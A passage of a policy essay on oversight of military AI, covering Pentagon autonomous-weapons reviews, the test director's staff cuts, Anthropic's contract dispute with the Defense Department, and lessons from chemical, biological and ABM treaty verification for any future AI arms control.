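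The president's memorandum describes the new version only in general terms. The new version must ensure "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command", and the department must review it every year. The memorandum also requires AI to be reliable, robust and controllable. The department could keep the senior review, shorten it or give the decision to lower-ranking officials without contradicting these aims. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favoured updating the existing definitions over replacing them.

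The Pentagon's plans for autonomy have changed. In April it revised its doctrine on choosing targets, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The new text says the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". An official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true, since the doctrine concerns the future and the official was describing current practice.

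### How independent the reviewers are

The senior review prevents the officers who want a weapon from approving it alone. In British terms, it belongs to the second line of defence. The under secretary for policy has no weapons programme to protect, but the under secretary for research and engineering promotes new technology, and the under secretary for acquisition is responsible for buying weapons. The head of the reviewers' department can also overrule or replace its civilian officials.

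That head, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, is now personally sponsoring autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026 he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone programmes together. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the two officials leading the project answer directly to him and want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. A reviewer who said that one of the command's main weapons needed another year of testing would be delaying a project that has a deadline and Hegseth's personal backing.

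The reviewers have some advantages over an outside body. They can see secret test results, they know what commanders intend to do with a weapon, and they can stop it by refusing to approve it. But Congress cannot rely on them to tell it when the department has accepted a poor weapon, and it has a different official for that purpose.

### The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation

Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it doubted that the armed services would report candidly on weapons they wanted to buy. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent, and the director reports to both Congress and the defence secretary.

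In operational tests, ordinary troops use a weapon in conditions close to combat. For a major programme, the services first buy a small batch, in a stage known as low-rate production. Before they can move to full-rate production, the director must report on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.

Like the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which can only advise, the director has no veto. The secretary may proceed with a weapon even after a highly critical report. But full-rate production must wait for the report, so the services have a reason to cooperate, and Congress gets the findings while it can still refuse to pay for more weapons.

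Under Directive 3000.09, the director also approves operational test plans for autonomous weapons in major programmes and in other programmes the office chooses to oversee. After a weapon enters service, the director can require more tests when its software changes. The office has a seat on the working group that supports the senior reviews, but the director is not one of the reviewers.

A rule that depends on production rates suits tanks better than software. If a new tank has a defect, the Army has to repair only the small first batch. An updated targeting model can reach every drone in a fleet in a day, long after the director reported on the version that troops tested. The director's power to require new tests therefore matters more for AI than the original report, and the director's office needs enough staff to track the updates.

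### The staff cuts of May 2025

In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46: 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. He also ended its contractor support. The department said an internal review had found that redundant work and work not required by law were slowing the delivery of weapons. It expected to save more than $300 million a year.

As the department says, several organisations test the same weapons. The Army, Navy and Air Force each have an operational test agency, and programme offices also run tests. But these organisations belong to the services, while the director's office was set up to check their work for Congress. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts reckless and argued that an office of that size might be unable to provide adequate oversight. Congress did not reduce the director's legal duties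 to match the smaller office.

A Senate committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would also create a robotics command with its own operational test authority, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. As of October 2026, the provision was only in the Senate's version. The services already test their own weapons, but this command's purpose would be to field drones quickly, and it would judge whether they were ready with half as many people as before available to check its work.

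NSPM-11 gives some of the work on AI testing to officials outside the test office. It requires the director of national intelligence and the defence secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, to propose standard methods for testing AI. It also calls for an AI test range if Congress provides the money. Better methods would help the test office, but it would still need independent staff to apply them.

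### The 2026 AI strategy

Hegseth issued the department's AI strategy as a memorandum in January 2026. It aimed to make the armed forces "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components", as quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Hegseth judged moving too slowly to be riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not fully behave as people intend. He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release.

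The strategy lists testing and certification among the possible obstacles to rapid fielding. It also created a board that can waive non-statutory requirements. The board cannot waive the test director's report, which the law requires before full-rate production. Directive 3000.09 and the department's ethical principles for AI are only policy, so they lack this protection.

The case for speed is strongest where troops are already under attack. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up approval of counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delaying a weapon alongside the risk of using it. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving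 the information they need.

Much of this is sensible, since repeating an identical review wastes time while drones threaten a base. But the memorandum requires a signed explanation for every rejected request, and officials must escalate delays that they cannot settle quickly. This puts much of the burden of justification on the person who refuses, whereas in British military aviation a unit that wants to depart from a rule has to provide the evidence. An inspector with doubts but no proof may find it easier to grant one of the interim approvals that the memorandum encourages.

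GAO, Congress's auditor, examined how well AI projects follow the department's softer rules, including its tenets for responsible AI. It surveyed officials from 10 of the more than 300 projects, including programs that identify targets. KJZZ reports that six of the 10 had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Four said their requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. The sample is too small to estimate how common these problems are, but it shows that they exist in projects close to the battlefield.

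In 2023 the office that helps staff apply the tenets was authorised to hire 10 people, and by February 2026 it had filled three of the posts. GAO reported that the department was unlikely to hire more. The British ministry's AI officers also complained of a shortage of experts and asked for more people.

### Anthropic's dispute with the department

As official checks weakened, Anthropic, a military supplier that makes the Claude models, tried to set limits through its contract. It wanted assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Hegseth said the company must allow any use the department considered lawful, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). His January strategy had already called for "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts.

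After Anthropic and the Pentagon failed to agree, Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude. Hegseth sought to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued.

In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated unlawfully against Anthropic for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law while it considered the case. Anthropic was still shut out of defence contracts but could work with other agencies. The rulings concerned how the government had treated the company and did not settle whether a supplier may control how an army uses its product.

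The White House then made the department's position general policy. Under NSPM-11, agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit government use. The memorandum is less direct, but a company that insisted on Anthropic's terms would risk losing its contracts. Other suppliers now know the terms the government expects, whatever the courts finally decide about Anthropic.

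### Whether a contract can replace regulation

The department's main argument is that lawful authority rests with the elected president, Congress, and the commanders who answer to them, not with Anthropic's unelected managers. Commanders also need to know that a system will work in combat. A supplier that could switch off a model because it disapproved of an operation would have power over the operation without any responsibility for the troops.

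Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible. The promise to keep to lawful uses is also weaker than it sounds, because no American statute bans autonomous weapons and the government has resisted a treaty that would. The main specific limits on these weapons are in a directive that the defence secretary can rewrite.

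The official's statement that current AI does not select or strike targets suggests that Anthropic's weapons clause would have had little effect on the department at the time. The disagreement was mostly about who should decide when that changes. The department has the better argument in principle, because accountable officials should make decisions about national defence, but its argument would be more persuasive if the officials who review its weapons were more independent of those who want them.

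Even a contract with strong safeguards would have been a poor substitute for a regulator. If it had banned fully autonomous attacks and the Army had connected the model to a drone on a classified network, Anthropic might never have found out. If it had found out, the parties could have disagreed about whether a drone with a supervisor who never intervenes is "fully" autonomous. A court could have taken years to decide, and the department could meanwhile have bought another company's model. NSPM-11 encourages using several suppliers, which makes the armed forces less dependent on any one of them but also weakens the bargaining power of a company that wants safeguards.

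A supplier can still contribute to safety, because it often knows a model's weaknesses better than the customer. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* notes that a company can no longer withdraw a deployed model on its own, even if it has safety concerns. Requiring approval for major updates has a good safety reason, since updates can invalidate earlier tests, but a supplier that discovered a dangerous fault would also need approval before making a major repair. A contract could at least oblige the supplier to report such faults to the test director as well as the programme office, while leaving the decision with the government.

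### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors for advanced AI. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It covers how the companies govern themselves, so an auditor could examine a developer's controls but would have no right under the accord to see how the military uses the model.

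The audits could help defence indirectly if they found a fault in a model before the department bought it. But NSPM-11 allows agencies to customise commercial models or build their own, and a company audit would reveal little about a model that the department had retrained on secret data and connected to a weapon. The senior reviewers and the test director's smaller staff would still have to check that system.

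## The chemical and biological weapons conventions

In the United States, the officials who review autonomous weapons belong to the same department that wants to field them. A treaty can add overseers who answer to other governments. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. Each treaty bans a whole class of weapon, from development to stockpiling, but lets armed forces work on defences, because testing equipment such as a gas mask requires an agent to test it against.

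### A ban defined by purpose

The chemical convention does not simply ban a list of substances. Under Article II, which the OPCW publishes on its website, any toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities consistent with that purpose. The permitted purposes are:

- peaceful uses, such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
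- military uses that do not depend on toxicity, such as a poisonous rocket fuel that an army burns for thrust
- law enforcement, including riot control.

A waterworks can therefore store tonnes of chlorine, but an army that fills shells with the same chlorine has made a chemical weapon.

Intentions are hard to prove, and a government caught with a poison will usually claim it was for research. The condition on types and quantities limits this excuse, because a laboratory that tests masks can justify a few grams of nerve agent but not a warehouse full. *Fundamental Provisions*, from the National Authority CWC, the Indian government office that applies the treaty, describes the condition as an objective element that protects against abuse of the intent element.

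A definition by purpose also covers poisons that nobody had thought of when diplomats wrote the treaty. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent not on any of the convention's three lists, or schedules, of chemicals. It was still a chemical weapon because its makers had no permitted purpose for it. But the schedules determine which chemicals states must routinely declare and inspectors routinely check, so the inspection system did not cover it. In 2019 member states added three families of chemicals and one single chemical to the strictest schedule, the first such change since 1997, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). The change took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack.

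### What a defence laboratory may make

The strictest list, Schedule 1, covers chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons and that have little or no peaceful use. Each state may hold at most one tonne of them in total, and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year. The limits for each kind of site are in an annex to the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*:

| Where the state makes them | Permitted purposes | Limit per year | Declared and inspected? |
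|---|---|---|---|
| A single small-scale facility | Protective, research, medical, pharmaceutical | Within the national tonne | Yes |
| One other facility | Protective | 10 kg | Yes |
| Further facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg each | Yes |
| Small laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Under 100 g each | No |

The annex also limits the equipment at the single small-scale facility. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and the production lines must not be set up to run continuously. Inspectors can check the size of a vessel more easily than a promise to produce only small amounts. The one-tonne limit is generous for testing masks and detectors, but a state must still be able to justify any amount it holds under that limit.

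The exemption for small laboratories reverses the usual pattern, in which defence work is exempt. A university can make 50 grams of a Schedule 1 chemical for medical research without telling the OPCW, but a defence laboratory that makes one gram to test a mask must declare it and admit inspectors. A state can make these chemicals for protective purposes at no more than two sites, so inspectors know where the riskiest permitted work takes place and can monitor it much more easily.

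The same annex requires states to give the highest priority to protecting people and the environment while producing these chemicals, but they follow their own national standards. If a country exempts its armed forces from those standards, the treaty does not provide replacements. OPCW inspectors look for weapons work and diverted chemicals, so a domestic regulator still has to check safety equipment such as ventilation.

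### A year of obligations

A defence laboratory that makes a few hundred grams a year to test protective suits, for example, falls under the 10 kg allowance. At least 180 days before it opens, the government must give the OPCW the laboratory's location and a detailed technical description. The government must also sign an agreement setting out how inspections will work.

By the end of March each year, the government declares what the laboratory did in the previous year. The declaration gives the quantity of each chemical that staff made, used, stored, received or sent elsewhere, and what they used it for. Because the work is protective, the government must also describe the production methods, which a medical facility of the same size does not have to do. By early October, the government must submit a forecast for the coming year, including when production will take place.

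The government must also give the OPCW 180 days' notice before the laboratory alters its production line, so a change decided in June can't start until December. If the laboratory wants to send a sample to an ally, both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days beforehand, and the ally may not pass the sample to a third country.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each state must have a national authority that collects declarations and acts as the contact for inspectors. The director of a facility does not normally deal directly with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. In Britain a civilian department responsible for energy has long been the national authority, so the defence ministry does not control the whole exchange. States must also make violations a crime under their own law, and a scientist who secretly makes a chemical weapon therefore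 risks prison.

The OPCW decides how often to inspect a site based on the risk it presents. At this laboratory, inspectors would check that staff had made only the declared chemicals, that the amounts matched the stated need, and that nobody had diverted any of them. Much of this is bookkeeping. If the laboratory began the year with 200 grams, made 300, used 350 in tests and sent 50 to an ally, it should have 100 left. If inspectors find only 60, the laboratory has to explain the missing 40. The 350 grams are the hardest to verify, because testing uses up the chemical and inspectors must rely largely on the laboratory's records.

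States also report each year on their wider programmes for protection against chemical weapons, but these reports are much less detailed than the declarations for a production site.

A more basic limit is that routine inspections leave out any laboratory the government never declared. UK government guidance for industry (2016) describes the inspections' aim as essentially to verify the site's declaration and confirm that its activities comply with the treaty.

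### Destroying the stockpiles

The convention's greatest success is the destruction of the weapons that states admitted having. Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia finished destroying its stockpile in 2017, and the United States destroyed the last of the declared agents in Kentucky in July 2023, under OPCW verification. Both countries missed the treaty's original deadline of 2007 and the latest permitted extension, which ran out in 2012.

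The treaty let inspectors visit each former chemical weapons plant up to four times a year at 48 hours' notice. They could go anywhere inside and fit seals that would show whether anyone had restarted production. A state that wanted to convert a plant to peaceful use had to remove its specialised equipment and any features that set the building apart from an ordinary factory. Inspectors then had unimpeded access for ten years.

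Inspectors can confirm that a government has destroyed everything it declared, but they cannot prove that the declaration was complete.

### The inspection nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections of undeclared sites. Any member state can ask the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to inspect any place in another member state at short notice. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The state can protect unrelated secrets through "managed access", for example by covering equipment or letting inspectors enter only a few rooms that they choose at random.

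No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, even though states have suspected others of violations. At the UN in October 2025, for example, the United States (2025) accused Iran of developing pharmaceutical-based agents as part of a chemical weapons programme, the kind of accusation a challenge inspection could test.

Governments have several reasons to avoid demanding inspections. To direct inspectors to the right building, the accuser may have to reveal what its spies know. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim that they have cleared it, even if it moved the evidence the day before. It may also respond by demanding an inspection of one of the accuser's laboratories. The threat of inspection may still deter some cheating, but it is probably becoming less effective because nobody has carried it out since 1997.

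The United States has also weakened the system through its own law. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the treaty contains no such right. The act also forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. The OPCW uses a network of laboratories that must pass regular proficiency tests, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for a student conference. If samples cannot leave the country, inspectors lose much of the benefit of that network. Congress wanted to protect military and commercial secrets, but the United States would find it hard to object if another government passed the same law.

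### Syria and Russia

Syria joined the convention in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. OPCW staff soon found gaps in the declaration, and chemical attacks continued. In 2018 member states authorized the OPCW to identify who was responsible for such attacks in Syria. Its investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine.

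In 2021 the member states imposed a mild penalty on Syria by suspending its voting rights in the OPCW, which they had never done to any country before. They can also refer serious cases to the UN Security Council, but Russia was Syria's ally and has a veto there. Inspectors gained wider cooperation only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The United States has since welcomed the new government's efforts to help the OPCW find and destroy what remains of the chemical weapons programme.

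The OPCW confirmed which nerve agent poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury in 2018, but its report did not name the attacker. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it. Less than six months before the poisoning, the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of Russia's entire declared chemical weapons stockpile.

The war in Ukraine shows how the purpose test works in combat. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use tear gas on rioters but bans it as a method of warfare. The United States told the UN that three OPCW reports had found riot control agents in munitions that Ukrainian forces recovered from the front line. It also accused Russia of repeatedly using a poison gas used in the First World War. The OPCW could analyse the munitions because Ukraine handed over samples. In 2023 member states voted Russia off the Executive Council, which reduced its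 influence but did not stop the war.

The OPCW has therefore been better at establishing facts than at stopping a determined government, but the facts have practical value. When Syria's government fell, its successors and foreign experts already had years of records showing which of Assad's declarations contained discrepancies.

### A biological ban without inspectors

The biological convention also defines its ban largely by purpose. Article I forbids states from developing, producing or keeping biological agents and toxins in types and quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It separately bans weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. Rubio (2025), in *Commemorating The 50th Anniversary Of The Biological Weapons Convention*, called the treaty a cornerstone of global security.

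Unlike the chemical convention, the Biological Weapons Convention contains no numerical limits. A limit by weight would be of little use for living organisms, because a small sample can grow. The treaty also has no equivalent of the OPCW. A handful of UN staff organise meetings and circulate documents, and states exchange yearly reports on their high-security laboratories and defence programmes. These reports, known as "confidence-building measures", began in the late 1980s. They are not legally binding, nobody checks them on site, and many states do not submit them.

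A state that suspects a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, alleging that American-supported laboratories in Ukraine were doing biological weapons work. The United States and Ukraine denied this, and only China voted with Russia for an investigation. Most governments found the evidence unconvincing, but there was no standing inspectorate to visit the laboratories and publish its findings. The lack of inspectors can therefore harm a falsely accused state as well as help a violator avoid detection.

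### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history while it was one of the three governments, with Britain and the United States, that kept the official documents of the Biological Weapons Convention. From the 1970s, much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian pharmaceutical network. Biopreparat and the military's own laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people.

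Biopreparat was an effective cover because some of its civilian work was real. Its institutes made vaccines and medicines, and a plant that can grow microbes for a vaccine has much of the equipment needed to grow them for a weapon. American satellite photographs of the buildings could not show what the scientists intended to do with the contents.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The United States suspected a leak and asked for an explanation, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave no country the right to inspect the site, and the official account stood for more than a decade. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a similar accident could have justified a challenge inspection.

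Western governments learned the scale of the programme mainly from people inside it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described work that intelligence agencies had largely missed. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and he ordered an end to the offensive programme.

### The inspections of the 1990s

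In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open their biological sites to one another, beginning with non-military sites and later including military ones. This trilateral process allowed experts to walk through a laboratory and question the staff, which the treaty did not provide for.

British and American teams visited Russian civilian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited sites in Britain and the United States. The visits led to new arguments because the Western teams saw equipment that seemed too large for the stated civilian work, and the Russians claimed to have found suspicious features at an American pharmaceutical company's plants. The two sides had no agreed standards for what a peaceful facility should look like, so they could interpret the same fermentation tank differently.

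The three governments then failed to agree on rules for visiting military sites, and the process faded out in the mid-1990s. The British and Americans never inspected the Russian military laboratories that worried them most. Russia's demand for equal access was reasonable in principle, but it gave each side a reason to refuse whenever the other asked for something sensitive.

The visits failed because the parties could stop cooperating as soon as access became uncomfortable. The OPCW has an advantage because its inspectors work for all the member states and follow rules that those states agreed to before any particular dispute arose.

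### The rejected protocol of 2001

From 1995 to 2001, states negotiated a protocol that would have given the biological convention an inspectorate. Governments would have had to declare certain laboratories, including biological defence sites. Inspectors would have made random visits to declared sites and investigated suspected violations, including at undeclared sites.

In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that further changes could not rescue it. It gave three main reasons:

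- Inspectors would probably miss a hidden programme, because a weapons laboratory can look like an ordinary one and clear away evidence quickly.
- Visits could expose trade secrets and reveal weaknesses in American biological defences.
- The protocol could weaken the controls on exporting sensitive equipment that the United States and its allies operated outside the treaty.

The first reason is partly valid. A random visit to a brewery or a vaccine factory would usually have found nothing illicit, and a cheating government could have declared its honest sites and hidden the others. But the protocol could have been useful without catching every violator, because a cheating government would have had to lie in writing, keep its records consistent and risk an investigation if a scientist defected. Protecting secrets was a more serious practical problem, since the United States had the largest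 biological defence programme and would have had to reveal the most. Managed access could have reduced the risk of exposing secrets but not removed it.

Other states could not continue without the country that had most of the world's leading biotechnology companies. The talks collapsed that year.

### Defence work that resembled weapons work

In September 2001 *The New York Times* disclosed three secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet biological bomblet. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small production plant from commercial equipment to learn whether terrorists could do so unnoticed. Another Pentagon agency had planned to recreate a modified strain that Russian scientists had described, to test whether the American vaccine worked against it.

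Officials defended all three as protective. An army needs to know how an enemy weapon would spread, and a vaccine that fails against a new strain gives soldiers false confidence. The plant had grown only harmless organisms. Nobody produced good evidence that the United States was planning to use biological weapons.

The strongest objection was to the bomblet, because the treaty's exception for protective purposes covers agents and toxins but not weapons or delivery equipment. The government's lawyers could reply that engineers had designed the copies for testing, not hostile use. That reading is possible, but another country could use it to justify almost any prototype. The United States had also left the projects out of its yearly reports to other states.

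If the Soviet Union had built the same bomblet, American analysts would probably have treated it as proof of a weapons programme. An outside inspector could have checked that there were few copies, that the tests used harmless material and that nobody was preparing a production line, though this would not have settled the legal question. Without an inspection, foreign governments had only a newspaper report and US assurances to rely on.

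### Where the talks stand

The treaty's members took up the question of verification again in 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. The group operates by consensus, so a single state can block its report. *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting of States* (2025), by CBW Events, an independent monitor of the talks, records that the December 2025 session ended without the planned final report. Delegates made only modest progress in February 2026.

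By the end of the latest session, held in Geneva in August, delegations had agreed formally or informally to 93.5% of the draft text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The outcome is less secure than that figure suggests, because agreement on any paragraph lapses if the whole report fails, and on the first day several delegations refused to confirm wording that they had accepted in informal talks. Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the text in earlier sessions. In August the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. Russia wanted delegations to consider its proposal that states report on their military laboratories abroad, a subject close to its 2022 complaint.

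The group has one session left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

Even full agreement on the draft in December would not create inspectors. The draft would set up one body to advise on science and another to help states cooperate on peaceful biology. On compliance, it would create a further working group to discuss verification measures. The treaty could therefore reach its sixtieth anniversary, in 2035, still without routine inspections, even as the technology advances. The chair opened the August session by citing recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature.

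### The American proposal for AI verification

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone ..." (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The announcement surprised many diplomats because the United States had opposed verification for more than two decades. Carnegie saw a meaningful opportunity for the treaty, and NTI, which works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, called the use of advanced technology a promising step.

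The details did not follow at the December meetings. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, reports that the United States submitted no working paper and held a lunchtime event instead. There, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control, suggested that AI could help states fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen DNA orders. He mentioned verification at the end without linking it to AI. The Trench is openly critical, but a more neutral report from CBW Events (2025) also found many aspects unresolved, though it noted that such a senior official's presence showed political attention.

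Some of DiNanno's ideas are practical. Many states lack the staff to complete their reports, and a program could compare thousands of scientific papers, purchases and declarations faster than any human team, though it can compare declarations only if states submit them. The Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that the proposal cannot create a verification regime that the members have not agreed to.

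False alarms would also be a problem. Suppose a program screens 10,000 laboratories, of which five hide weapons work. If it flags 90% of the violators and only 2% of the others, it will flag four or five violators and about 200 innocent laboratories, so roughly one alarm in 45 would be right. The results would be very useful to inspectors choosing where to go, but they would be a poor basis for accusing a government. States would also ask who had trained the program and on what data, since a tool built by one country's intelligence agencies might flag that country's rivals more readily than its friends.

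A year after the proposal, Trump told the same assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. The two positions do not strictly conflict, since the proposal was to use AI to enforce a treaty, not to place AI itself under international control. But an AI system that "everyone can trust" would need shared rules on its data and testing, and other governments may doubt that the United States would accept them.

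### Applying a purpose test to AI

For AI, a ban defined by purpose would work better than a list of banned programs. The first addition to the chemical schedules came 22 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force, and a list of forbidden algorithms would be out of date within months. A treaty could instead ban developing AI for a particular use, such as attacking people without human approval, while still allowing the same image-recognition software to be used for mountain rescue.

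Defensive work on military AI would be hard to tell from offensive work, as it was with the bomblet. An army that wants to protect its bases from autonomous drones needs a realistic swarm to practise against, and the software for that swarm is close to the software for a real attack. States could follow the chemical convention and confine such work to one or two declared laboratories, with yearly reports and no exemption for small military projects. This would not show what the programmers intended, but it would make an attack program found anywhere else much harder to excuse.

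The condition on quantity is harder to apply to AI. An inspector who finds a tonne of nerve agent can tell from the amount alone that it is meant for weapons. Software, like germs, is too easy to copy for a limit on quantity to mean much. For very large models, a limit on the computing power used in training could partly substitute for a limit on quantity, but an army can adapt an existing model to a new weapon with far less computing power.

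Software also leaves fewer physical traces than chemical weapons do. A chemical weapons plant needs special equipment for handling poisons, and samples may reveal residues long after production stops. A server used to train a targeting program can process the army's payroll the next day without any change to the building.

Even challenge inspections would need to be redesigned for AI. The chemical convention lets a state keep inspectors outside the disputed area for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country, and lets it log off its computers to protect secrets. Chemical residues may well survive that wait, but staff could erase a model in minutes, and inspectors could not examine one on computers that were logged off. AI inspectors would need access to the computers and to logs, recorded during the work, that the operator could not alter.

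A treaty on military AI would also need insiders willing to report violations. Pasechnik disclosed the purpose of Biopreparat, which had not been clear from satellite images. An engineer in a military AI laboratory may be the only source outsiders have on what a program is meant to do, so a treaty that protected her from prosecution for reporting a violation could help verification more than another satellite would.

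## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Strategic Defense Initiative

The biological convention bans development but gives other states no way to check compliance. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, also restricted development and had no inspectors. But its negotiators made the ban start at a stage of work that satellites could detect. From 1983 the ban constrained the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), an American programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles, even though SDI never deployed a weapon.

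### Why two rivals limited their own defences

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system shoots down long-range missiles or their warheads in flight. One nuclear warhead can destroy a city, so a system that defends cities has to stop nearly every warhead. An attacker can usually add warheads and decoys for less than the defender spends on stopping them. In the 1960s the Soviet Union began building a simple defence, which helped persuade the United States to put several warheads on each missile. The Soviet Union soon did the same.

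A partial defence could also make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and its rival can intercept 100. If the country launches them all, 900 get through. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 850 on the ground, its defence can stop 100 of the remaining 150, so only 50 get through. Each side might then see an advantage in attacking first.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty banned nationwide missile defences. A 1974 amendment limited each country to one site with up to 100 interceptors. Article V, in the copy held by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, also forbade the parties to "develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems or components that are sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based. A fixed site protects one area and takes years to build. A country that had already tested interceptors on ships or satellites could extend its defence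 much faster, perhaps before its rival could respond.

### Where research ended and development began

The treaty does not define "development". The negotiators knew that neither country could check what the other's scientists did indoors. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in 1972 that the ban applied once a prototype or "breadboard" model (a rough working assembly) left the laboratory for field testing. Soviet negotiators appeared to accept this, but the two sides never wrote it into the treaty.

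Under the treaty, engineers could build an infrared missile tracker on a laboratory bench, but they could not put a prototype on a satellite and point it at a missile in flight. Each country used its own satellites and sensors to watch for such tests, and the treaty forbade deliberate concealment.

| System | Laboratory research | Field testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptors, launchers and radars at fixed land sites | Allowed | Allowed at agreed test ranges | Up to 100 interceptors at one site |
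| New technology, such as lasers, at fixed land sites | Allowed | Allowed at agreed test ranges | Banned unless both sides amended the treaty |
| Anything at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land platforms | Allowed | Banned | Banned |

### Sofaer's broad reading

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) began the following year as a research programme, meant to help a later president decide in the early 1990s whether to build a missile defence. In the Reagan Library's *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985), the Defense Department promised to observe Smith's limit by doing only research short of field-testing a prototype.

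In October 1985 the administration announced a different reading of the treaty. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the ban on testing mobile and space-based systems did not cover new technologies such as lasers and particle beams. He had three main arguments:

- Article II describes an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Sofaer took this as the full list of what Article V covers.
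- Agreed Statement D, attached to the treaty, deals with future systems "based on other physical principles". He thought it would be redundant if the treaty already banned them.
- He believed the secret negotiating record showed that Soviet negotiators had refused to limit the testing of future systems.

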